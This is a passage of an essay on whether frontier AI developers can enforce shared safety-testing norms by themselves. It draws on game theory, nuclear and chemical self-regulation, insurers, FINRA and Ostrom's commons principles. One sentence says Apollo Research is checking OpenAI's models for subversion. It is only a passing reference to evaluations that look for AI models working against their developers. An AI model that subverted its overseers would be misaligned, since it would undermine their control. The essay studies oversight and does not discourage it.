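The dispute became public in December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of reducing the evaluation to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which covered the company's largest such training run and included transcripts, monitoring systems and contact with staff. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo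 will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Even a successful pilot would give the other developers only part of the information they need, because Apollo is checking for subversion by OpenAI's models, not whether OpenAI is keeping to a pace that its rivals have agreed on. If Anthropic's evaluators study different questions under different terms, nobody can compare the two reports, so a norm shared by several firms needs evaluators who ask each firm the same questions. METR may be best placed to do this because it is already working with OpenAI and has been discussing a pilot with Anthropic.

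### Penalties that private parties can impose

An evaluator can report a lapse but cannot punish it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that the company fix what they find. With no state to impose that requirement, firms would have to rely on private parties to penalise lapses by withholding something of value.

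Rivals can punish a firm that skips its tests by withholding their test methods and lists of known failures. They can keep testing while they exclude the offender, which avoids the main drawback of a grim trigger. But the loss to the offender has to be large. Suppose the running example's firms also pool their findings, and membership is worth w a round to each firm. A firm that skips its tests gains 6 in the first round and is expelled. It then loses w in every later round, but still gains 6 because it has no reason to resume testing. With a discount factor of 0.9, expulsion deters the firm only if 6 + 9(6 − w) is no more than 0, so w must be at least 6.67. Few pools of findings would be worth more to a firm than all it saves by skipping its tests. Expulsion also turns a firm that lapsed once into a permanent free rider.

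A public accusation is easy to make and reaches customers, employees and politicians at once, but the accused can dispute the facts. Readers of Meinke's complaint, for example, could not judge between him and Chen without seeing the access terms and requests. An accusation is more credible when both sides have agreed beforehand on who will establish the facts.

Large business customers could refuse to buy a model without an evaluator's report. They would do so mostly to avoid failures that might hurt them, so this would add little protection for other people. An insurer could refuse to cover a careless firm or charge it more, as insurers have done in nuclear power. This would put pressure on the firm only if the insurer can judge the risk and the firm needs the policy.

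Cloud suppliers may have the most power to enforce shared norms, because developers need enormous amounts of computing. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, discusses proposals for suppliers to keep records of what customers run, verify compliance and cut off offenders. Ansari finds that fifteen of twenty mechanisms for controlling models in use already have a technical basis in commercial products. These mechanisms work much less well if the company running the model doesn't cooperate, and suppliers have little control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on other hardware. Suppliers also have conflicts of interest. Google builds models and sells computing, and both Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. A supplier that cut off a developer would lose one of its largest customers, probably to a competing supplier.

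Staff can leave, which may hurt a firm more than a fine would. A departing employee may also disclose a problem, or at least signal that there is one. KJZZ notes that lawmakers paid attention to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned about where the technology was heading. More employees may be willing to act. Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development, and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of the staff at frontier developers. But signing a petition is much easier than resigning, and when the most worried employees leave, the firm loses the people most likely to notice the next lapse.

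### Merchants and diamond dealers

Traders have sometimes made private penalties work well. At the Champagne fairs of medieval France, merchants from distant towns dealt with people they might never meet again, and a cheat could go home before a local court could act. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how private judges who could not seize goods could still keep such merchants honest.

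In their model, each merchant pays the judge a small fee before a deal to ask whether the other merchant has any unpaid judgments. If the other cheats him, he can pay a further fee to complain, and the judge may award damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge then records the debt and tells anyone who asks. Suppose a merchant can gain 10 by cheating and the judge would award 15. If a clean record is worth more than 15 in future trade, he would pay the damages and end up 5 worse off than if he had been honest, so he doesn't cheat.

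The system relies on self-interest. A merchant has a reason to pay for information about his partner because he cannot complain later if he fails to ask. A victim complains because he hopes to collect damages. Other merchants avoid someone with an unpaid judgment because he will probably cheat them too. The judge stays honest as long as his future fees are worth more than a bribe.

*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes a similar system among diamond dealers in New York. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club agree to take their disputes to the club's own arbitrators. The club keeps a case secret if the loser pays. Otherwise, it posts his picture and a notice where other dealers will see it, and tells diamond exchanges in other countries. Dealers often hand over valuable stones on trust, so a dealer with a bad reputation can do little business anywhere. The system still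 relies partly on the state, since courts will enforce the arbitrators' awards.

Frontier developers lack most of what made these systems work. A merchant knew when he had been cheated and how much he had lost, whereas a skipped safety test may harm nobody for years and then harm strangers. Diamond dealers could shun one colleague and easily buy from another, but a customer who shuns one of four developers gives up a large part of the market. Customers also don't protect themselves by shunning a careless developer, because its models may work well for ordinary tasks. A developer doesn't need its rivals' trust to sell to the public. The merchants' judge earned fees from many traders, but an embedded evaluator depends on the company it is judging.

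Developers could still copy the rule that an offender who pays returns to good standing. Unlike permanent expulsion, letting a firm rejoin the pool after it runs the missed tests and pays for a fresh evaluation would give it a reason to start testing again.

### Who does the punishing

Frontier developers would probably have to punish one another without the damages that gave merchants a reason to complain. In the running example, a firm gains 6 by skipping its tests while the other three test. Suppose each of the three can make that firm lose 2.5, perhaps by ending a joint project, but loses 1 itself by doing so. If all three punish the firm, it loses 7.5, which is enough to deter it. If only two do, it loses 5 and still comes out 1 ahead.

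The penalty also has to be likely. A loss of 7.5 deters the firm only if its rivals catch at least 80 per cent of lapses. If they also wrongly punish careful firms 10 per cent of the time, they must catch at least 90 per cent, because deterrence depends on how much skipping the tests raises the chance of punishment. Better monitoring can therefore make up for weaker penalties. If the rivals caught every lapse and never blamed a careful firm, a total penalty just above 6 would be enough.

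Whether the three firms punish the offender depends on what each expects the others to do. If their penalty brings the offender back to testing, each gives up 1 and gains 4 in the next round. The penalty works only if all three join in, so none can leave it to the others, and a firm that punishes while another stands aside loses 1 for nothing. If the two others decide independently, a firm should join in only if each of them is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. Weakest-link testing poses the same problem of trust. A meeting at which all three commit to the penalty might solve it, unless competition law prevents them from agreeing on a joint boycott.

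A more powerful penalty can make free riding worse. If each firm could impose a loss of 3.5, any two would be enough. The third could stand aside, save 1 and still gain 4. Each firm would prefer to be the third, so fewer than two may act. An offender that can retaliate makes this worse by singling out whichever firm acts first. If retaliation raised a punisher's own loss above 4, no firm would punish to gain one more round of testing, though a patient firm might if it expected the offender to keep testing for many rounds.

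Some penalties benefit the firm that imposes them, so it has no reason to leave the punishing to others. For example, a rival can recruit a careless firm's best researchers, or win its customers by publicising the lapse. But the rival would gain just as much from a false accusation, so these penalties are safe only if someone independent establishes the facts first.

Each firm could also leave a deposit of 7.5 with a neutral party, which would keep the money if an agreed evaluator found that the firm had skipped its tests. No rival would then have to volunteer to punish. If the evaluator catches 90 per cent of lapses and wrongly blames 10 per cent of careful firms, the same error rates as before, the deposit is just large enough to cancel the gain from skipping tests. A firm that lost its deposit would have to replace it, and if it refused, everyone would know at once that it had left the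 arrangement. But a deposit this large gives the firm a strong reason to limit what the evaluator sees, so the agreement would have to treat a refusal of access as a failed test.

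## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs or pays for to write rules for its members and check whether they follow them, with or without oversight from a government agency. American nuclear power companies founded one after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and American chemical companies gave a similar job to their trade association ten years later. The nuclear programme seems to have changed companies' behaviour much more than the chemical one did.

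### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes INPO staff and people from other companies' plants. They spend about two weeks watching the operators, reading maintenance records and questioning staff. Someone who runs a similar reactor can spot bad habits that don't break any written rule. The plant then gets a confidential report and a rating from 1 (best) to 5.

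INPO does not publish its plant ratings, but it has shown them to the industry's chief executives at a closed annual meeting, with each company's name attached. An executive with a bad rating had to face peers whose own plants might have to close if his had an accident. A bad rating also costs money, because the operators insure one another through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which expects its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

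*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), based on well over a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and presents INPO as a powerful force for change afterwards. Confidentiality probably helped, because staff can admit mistakes to an inspector more easily if the report won't reach a newspaper or a courtroom. But it also means the public can't check how strict INPO is.

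### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much this kind of pressure can achieve by itself. According to the *Peach Bottom chronology* by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984 and called the problems longstanding. In 1985 an inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, saw an operator dozing at the controls.

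The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body, then told the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that the problem included its senior management as well as the control room. The company's two top executives left the following year.

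INPO had noticed the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings didn't reverse it. The executives lost their jobs only after the regulator, the NRC, had acted. INPO can also take its concerns to the NRC, so an operator that ignores INPO risks regulatory action as well as its peers' disapproval. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

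### Whether the reactors became safer

American reactors began to run more smoothly. In 1980 the average reactor had roughly seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 1990 it had fewer than two. The industry produced about 56 per cent of its maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. Badly run plants spend a lot of time shut down for repairs, so output gives some indication of how well plants are run, though it is not a measure of safety.

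It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience with their reactors. Every operator joined INPO at about the same time, which left no American plants outside it for comparison. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) mentions this as a common difficulty with self-regulation in concentrated industries.

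The absence of another severe accident is only weak evidence that self-regulation made the nuclear industry safer. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that the Commission saw about a 50-50 chance of another severe accident within twenty years. None occurred in that time, but on those odds the industry had about an even chance of avoiding one without improving.

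### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox cite polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contain more than a hundred management practices. The codes prescribe procedures but not results. One code calls for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, without giving an amount. King and Lenox remark that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

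Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

King and Lenox tested the programme with data on 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 to 160 of those firms belonged to the programme at any time, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox took the toxic releases that American law requires each plant to report, weighted them by toxicity, and compared the total with that expected of a plant of the same size in the same line of business.

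Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. In some of King and Lenox's calculations, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members after joining, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. They therefore hesitated to say that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not helped.

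The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept improving at their old rate. King and Lenox suggest, as one explanation, that the programme drew campaigners' attention to the firms outside it. Membership may have worked partly as a "smoke screen" that made careless companies look careful.

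### Different results for pollution and accidents

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubted that King and Lenox had fully accounted for which companies join. A useful programme can look useless if companies join to get help with stubborn pollution problems, and a useless one can look good if they were about to clean up anyway. Comparing the same firm before and after it joins would help, but few firms joined or left during the study period.

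One study used conditions at a company's other plants to help separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from the company's reasons for joining. Pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, but it would not directly change what Dow's plant in Louisiana releases. This approach can work as long as new ways of cutting pollution don't spread from one plant to the next.

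In data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, researchers found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In some calculations, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 per cent, which is more than the average plant's yearly reduction. Using a larger sample, they later estimated that membership raised total pollution by about 16 per cent.

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 per 100 plants a year and other plants had 1.12, but members may have run more dangerous plants to begin with. To allow for this, the researchers used the fact that some firms had to reduce hazardous air pollution by law and so could join at little extra cost. Those legal duties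 affected whether a firm joined but probably not how often its workers were hurt.

On this estimate, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 per cent. The size of the effect is very uncertain, and the estimate is statistically significant only by a lenient test. There was no clear effect on fatal accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) also matches members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. This method gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30 per cent.

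Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the results differ because preventing accidents was already nearly in a company's own interest. Accidents injure a company's workers, expose it to lawsuits and raise its insurance costs. Managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention. Chief executives of leading firms pressed laggards to do so at the programme's quarterly regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law left several of the pollutants unregulated, so a company might gain nothing from the expense.

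The testing example shows why mild pressure could work in one case and fail in the other. A firm in that example loses 6 by testing. If testing also saved it 5 in insurance and legal costs, the embarrassment of not testing would only have to outweigh the remaining loss of 1. Without those savings, it would have to outweigh the full 6. AI developers might similarly respond to peer pressure about failures that annoy their own customers, but ignore it when the likely victims are strangers.

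### When outsiders began to check

Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry telling its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, the association's revised programme required every member to get third-party certification instead of vouching for itself.

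Third-party certification, the remedy many critics had wanted, had no measurable effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members and non-members before and after certification began, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no significant difference in the frequency or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years.

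Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could have escaped notice. But certification may also achieve little, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without confirming that the system reduces pollution. Evaluations of AI developers could have the same problem if they check that a developer has a testing policy but not what the tests found or how the developer responded.

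The programme was better at protecting the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major crisis, and less once the industry had formed its self-regulatory institution. That was a success for the companies but is more worrying for the public, because a company that no longer suffers from other companies' accidents has less reason to insist that they prevent them. King and Lenox point out that overfishing hurts fishermen directly, while pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through its reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing the pollution.

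### Why the nuclear programme was stronger

The two programmes differed in nearly everything that theory says should matter.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals before certification |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A few dozen operators, covering every plant | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 firms |
| Competition | Mostly regional monopolies with regulated prices | Direct competition for customers |
| Who checked | INPO staff and people from other plants | Each company checked itself |
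| Penalties | Bad ratings before peers, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | Embarrassment at meetings, and expulsion in theory |
| Regulator | Could close a plant | Enforced pollution and workplace laws, but not the codes |

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences was decisive, but competition probably mattered. In the 1980s, a nuclear operator could not take customers from a company in another state, so it lost little by explaining how it had solved a problem. Frontier developers are also few, but they compete at least as directly as the chemical companies did.

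INPO kept its ratings secret, but the small audience that saw them understood them and could act on them. Outsiders could look up a chemical plant's toxic releases, so visibility alone doesn't explain the difference. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but don't compete with it. They note that becoming informed would be much harder in most industries, because they studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules.

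Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which operators knew INPO could call in. POGO thought the NRC was fairly weak, and reported that between 1984 and 1996 it had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring operators to improve anything. An NRC official had complained about the industry's influence in 1987. If POGO is right, either INPO did more to improve safety than accounts that credit a strong regulator suggest, or it benefited from a threat that the NRC seldom had to carry out.

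### Insurers as private regulators

Nuclear insurers make companies pay for bad conduct, which Responsible Care never did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers can do this in other industries, including AI. Besides charging a careless company more or refusing to cover it, an insurer can inspect the company, pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. But insurance also makes carelessness cheaper for the insured company, a problem economists call moral hazard.

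Which effect is larger depends on what the insurer can see. A firm might have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing 10 billion dollars of damage, and testing that costs 20 million might halve the risk. If the insurer charges 100 million whether or not the firm tests, the firm saves 20 million by not testing. If the insurer can verify the tests and charges 50 million to a firm that runs them, testing leaves the firm 30 million better off. So to verify tests, the insurer needs much the same access to a developer as an embedded evaluator does.

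Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, because markets do least to prevent those. For AI, he recommends a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, that covers a few major developers for disasters, because competing insurers may underprice cover to win business. He does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires developers to buy cover, which would involve the state again. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

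Insurers may also be too small. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the coverage on a single airliner, and that the government provides further coverage above that. Nuclear plants already had insurance before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it did not prevent the accident.

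### Restraint that keeps a law away

A more sceptical reading is that companies restrain themselves only when they fear that the state will otherwise do so. Andrew King, one of the two researchers who first tested Responsible Care, says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. Nash studied American trade associations' environmental codes and found them only in industries that citizens and governments thought untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

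*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how the threat of legislation can lead firms to regulate themselves. Consumers can get a law passed, but organising a campaign takes effort. If firms restrain themselves enough beforehand, the law would add too little to make the campaign worthwhile.

In a hypothetical example, a law would require 10 units of restraint, each worth 3 to consumers and costing the industry 2. Campaigning for the law would cost consumers 12. If the firms do nothing, consumers will campaign, because the law is worth 30 to them. If the firms volunteer 6 units, the law would add only 4 more, worth no more than the 12 the campaign would cost, so consumers have no reason to campaign. The firms pay 12 instead of the 20 they would have paid under the law. Consumers get 18, the same as they would have had from the law after paying for the campaign.

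If a campaign costs K, the firms have to volunteer 10 − K/3 units, so they must do more when campaigning becomes cheaper. If K falls from 12 to 6, for example, they have to volunteer 8 units instead of 6.

Maxwell and colleagues tested this prediction with data on toxic chemical releases. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how easily people could organise, and found that higher membership led firms to release less. This fits the model, but people who join conservation groups are also customers, employees and neighbours, and firms may have been responding to them in those roles rather than to the fear of a law.

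*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This gives companies a reason to bring in the last holdout, but it also means that a weak programme can leave the public without a stronger law.

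The threat of a law can even reduce free riding. Suppose four equal firms split the 6 units, at a cost of 3 per firm. If one firm does nothing, the total falls short, the campaign goes ahead, and the law costs each firm 5. So each firm does better to do its share if it expects the other three to do theirs. But this works only if campaigners can see how much the firms restrain themselves. When firms test in private, a firm can skip its tests without provoking a campaign.

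### A threat is not enforcement

A norm sustained by fear of legislation is still not enforced by the state, because no court or agency fines a company for breaking a norm that has not become law. The companies still have to agree on the rules, check one another and deal with offenders. The possibility of a law gives them all a reason to cooperate, much as the possibility of an accident does.

That seems right, and it means self-regulation under threat still counts as self-regulation. But an arrangement that depends on a threat may decay when the threat fades. If the cost of a campaign in the example rises from 12 to 24, the firms need to volunteer only 2 units, and at 30 they need to volunteer none. Success could also weaken the threat, because after some quiet years people lose interest and campaign groups lose members.

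Neither the nuclear nor the chemical industry provides a clean test of self-regulation without state enforcement. The NRC could still close a plant long after Three Mile Island, so we can't tell how nuclear operators would have behaved without a regulator. Michael Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the chemical industry's general improvement came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production.

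Some safety measures can outlast the pressure that led companies to adopt them. A chemical plant that has installed a scrubber to remove pollutants from its exhaust gas will probably keep using it. Safety testing is less likely to last, because a developer must decide again with each new model whether to spend time and money on it. Trained staff and settled procedures would make that decision easier, but a company can cut both in a bad year.

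### Brokers with a state agency above them

American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory organisation that is already backed by law, so it does not depend on the threat of future law. Thomas describes how the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) governs more than three thousand competing firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Industry fees fund FINRA's budget of about 1.3 billion dollars.

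FINRA writes the detailed rules, but the SEC can reject them. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has sixty days to reverse them. Major changes need SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. A majority of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. Members can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

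FINRA differs from Responsible Care most in the effect of expulsion. A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so a firm that loses its membership loses its business, whereas a chemical company could leave its trade association and go on making chemicals. Rivals also can't gain customers by staying out of FINRA. A statute gives FINRA these powers, so it is evidence only of what firms can do with state enforcement behind them.

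State supervision has not prevented scandals either. In 1994, economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many shares. The dealers were keeping closely to a norm that held the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. The SEC then required a more varied governing board, with seats for the public.

Bernard Madoff's fraud escaped both FINRA and the SEC for years before it collapsed in 2008, and FINRA created an office for whistleblowers afterwards. Thomas, who would like a body similar to FINRA for AI, argues that a fraudster can hide more easily among thousands of brokers than among a dozen developers. He concedes that each developer would have far more political influence than a typical broker, so their regulator would need to be more willing to confront them.

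## Conditions under which community governance lasts

The nuclear and chemical programmes differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show which differences mattered most. Shared forests, fishing grounds and irrigation canals give researchers many more cases to compare. Economists call such a resource a commons, meaning that it is hard to keep people out and that whatever one person takes is unavailable to others.

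### What long-lived commons share

Elinor Ostrom looked for specific rules that worked everywhere and gave up, because successful groups used such different ones. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she instead proposed eight broader design principles that long-lived commons tended to have and failed ones to lack:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who get more from the resource put more into it.
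3. Most people who have to follow the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and either are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, small groups of users belong to larger ones.

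Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested these principles on 77 cases studied by other researchers. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven, and recorded which were present in successful and failed cases. The totals vary by principle because many case studies didn't mention every one.

| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures |
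|---|---|---|
| Monitors answer to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Burdens match benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Clear membership | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Monitors are at work | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Users help to change rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap settlement of disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
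| Clear limits to the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Government lets users make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Small groups within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Two forests in Nepal show why it matters whom monitors answer to. In one, villagers hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, villagers did not supervise them, and by the end of the study people were starting to cut too much timber. By the same reasoning, an evaluator working inside an AI developer should answer to all the firms that rely on its report, not only to that developer.

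These are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way. In a study of 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villages hired guards when their forests were already in trouble. Groups that get along well may also find it easier to set up monitors and fair rules.

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, re-examined 69 of the cases using a stricter definition of success, which also ruled out conflict among users. Successful cases had 8.7 of the eleven principles on average and failed ones had 4.3. They concluded that the presence of any single principle is a poor guide to success, which depends on having several together. They had complete information for only 27 cases, and their reading of the case studies sometimes differed from that of Cox and colleagues.

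### How a safety norm differs from a commons

People who share a commons need to keep others out, but firms that share a safety norm need to bring in everyone who could do serious damage. If a lake can support a catch of 100 tonnes a year and four boats take 25 tonnes each, a fifth boat that takes another 25 will run down the stock. The four can protect it by keeping the fifth off the lake. Safety testing doesn't use anything up, so a fifth developer can adopt the others' tests without making them less safe. If they shut it out, it can still cause an accident that hurts them all.

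Users of a commons can also measure how much of the resource remains. Among four American oyster fisheries, the two that regularly assessed their stocks appeared more sustainable. Developers have no such stock to measure, so they have to check one another's conduct directly.

The evidence on clear membership applies poorly to AI developers, but the evidence on monitoring, penalties and fair burdens applies better because those principles address free riding, which communities and AI developers both face.

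### What else helps

Bowles and Gintis name four things that help communities govern themselves. Members should own the results of their success or failure, and be able to watch and penalise one another. Communities also need a favourable legal environment. Someone also has to promote equal treatment and enforce laws against discrimination, because communities often treat outsiders badly.

Worker-owned plywood firms in Oregon and Washington are a good example of how ownership can help community governance last. When one firm became a cooperative, it cut its supervisory staff by three quarters, because workers who shared the profits had good reason to monitor one another. These cooperatives competed successfully for two generations, until the industry moved to the south-east.

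The evidence is strongest for watching and penalising, because it includes controlled experiments as well as field cases. The case for a favourable legal environment rests mostly on comparisons such as Taiwanese and South Indian irrigation, and the failed commons in the table often had governments that let them make their own rules. Equal treatment doesn't belong on a list of conditions for persistence, because it makes a community fairer but doesn't necessarily make it last longer. Bowles and Gintis cite a finding that Americans take part less in local organisations where the population is racially mixed. An exclusive group may therefore be quite durable, which is a reason to worry about the firms a pact leaves out.

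Askell and colleagues derive their five factors from a game between two firms. Let p be the chance that a firm gives to its rival's cooperating. Its payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. It does better to cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Firms are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other to do so, when they all gain a lot from cooperating, and when they would all lose if none of them did. Cooperation is also more likely when a firm that cooperates loses little if a rival defects, and when a firm that defects gains little over rivals that cooperate.

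Suppose a firm gains 6 if it and its rival both comply, loses 6 if it complies alone, gains 4 if it defects alone, and gains nothing if both defect. It does better by complying only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will comply. If it can notice a defection sooner, so that it loses only 2 by complying alone, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. But if it would gain more than 6 by defecting alone, no amount of trust makes complying the better choice. In November 2026, OpenAI had the loss from complying alone in mind when it called for common standards so that companies that take longer to test don't lose out to faster ones, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports.

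### One list, applied to frontier developers

The three lists overlap. Ownership, shared gains, shared losses and fair burdens concern whether a member has enough at stake in keeping the norm. Ostrom's monitors do much the same job as the mutual watching that Bowles and Gintis recommend. Trust depends on the other conditions and on past behaviour, so it needs no separate entry. Under the theory of repeated games, members must also expect to go on dealing with one another.

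| Condition | Evidence | Do frontier developers meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who could cause serious harm takes part | Mostly theory, since field cases concern keeping people out | No. Some foreign and open-weight developers are outside any likely pact. |
| Members share gains and losses, and burdens match benefits | Fairly strong, but from few cases | Partly. A disaster could hurt them all, but much of the harm would fall on others. |
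| Defecting gains little and complying alone costs little | Mostly theory | No. Close rivals compete for the same customers. |
| Members can check one another through monitors who answer to them | Strong, from field cases and experiments | Partly. Some have admitted evaluators, but with limited access and no duty to rivals. |
| Penalties start small and disputes end quickly | Moderate, from field cases | No. They have no agreed penalties or arbitrator. |
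| Members can revise their rules, and the law helps | Moderate for revising rules, weaker for the law's help | Partly. Each can change its own policies, but competition law may restrict joint ones. |
| Members expect to keep dealing with one another | Mostly theory | Doubtful. Rapid progress could leave one firm far ahead. |

The developers don't clearly meet any of the conditions. A group doesn't have to meet them all, since successful commons lacked an average of two or three of Ostrom's eleven principles, but the developers fall short on more than that.

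### Newcomers and outsiders

New entrants can break up an established commons. On Chilika Lake in India, outsiders began competing with the traditional fishing communities for the catch in the 1990s, and in 1999 the conflict led to the shooting of four community members.

Restraint may even encourage entry. Suppose the leading developers' models improve by 10 points a year, and so do those of an outsider that is 8 points behind, so the outsider never catches up. If the leaders agree to slow to 5 points a year, it catches up in about nineteen months. If they slow only to 8 points a year, it takes four years. The leaders will probably want to abandon the agreement before the outsider catches up, so a norm that slows them only slightly, such as one requiring some common tests, should survive entry better than one that halves the pace of development.

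Open-weight models make entry easier, because a newcomer can start from a model that someone else paid to train. People who download a model can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model. An agreement among developers therefore has to cover the decision to release weights, because afterwards there may be no identifiable firm to watch or penalise.

Small developers may also have less reason to join. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes David Sacks, co-chair of the American president's science and technology council, objecting that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of safety rules. He was criticising a proposed law, but his point also applies to voluntary norms. A test that costs 50 million dollars is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a firm with sales of 50 billion dollars, but 10 per cent for a firm with sales of 500 million.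 In one Andean irrigation system, every farmer helps maintain the canals in proportion to the land he irrigates. Developers could similarly pay into a testing fund in proportion to their revenue and all face the same tests.

Foreign rivals are harder to bring in. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier developers warned that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. Ostrom's principle of small groups within larger ones suggests that developers could first agree within each country and then link the national agreements, much as farmers' groups on each branch of a canal may belong to an organisation for the whole canal. But of the eleven principles, this one has the weakest support. A national group may also refuse to act until it sees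 the foreign group act.

### Changes within the group

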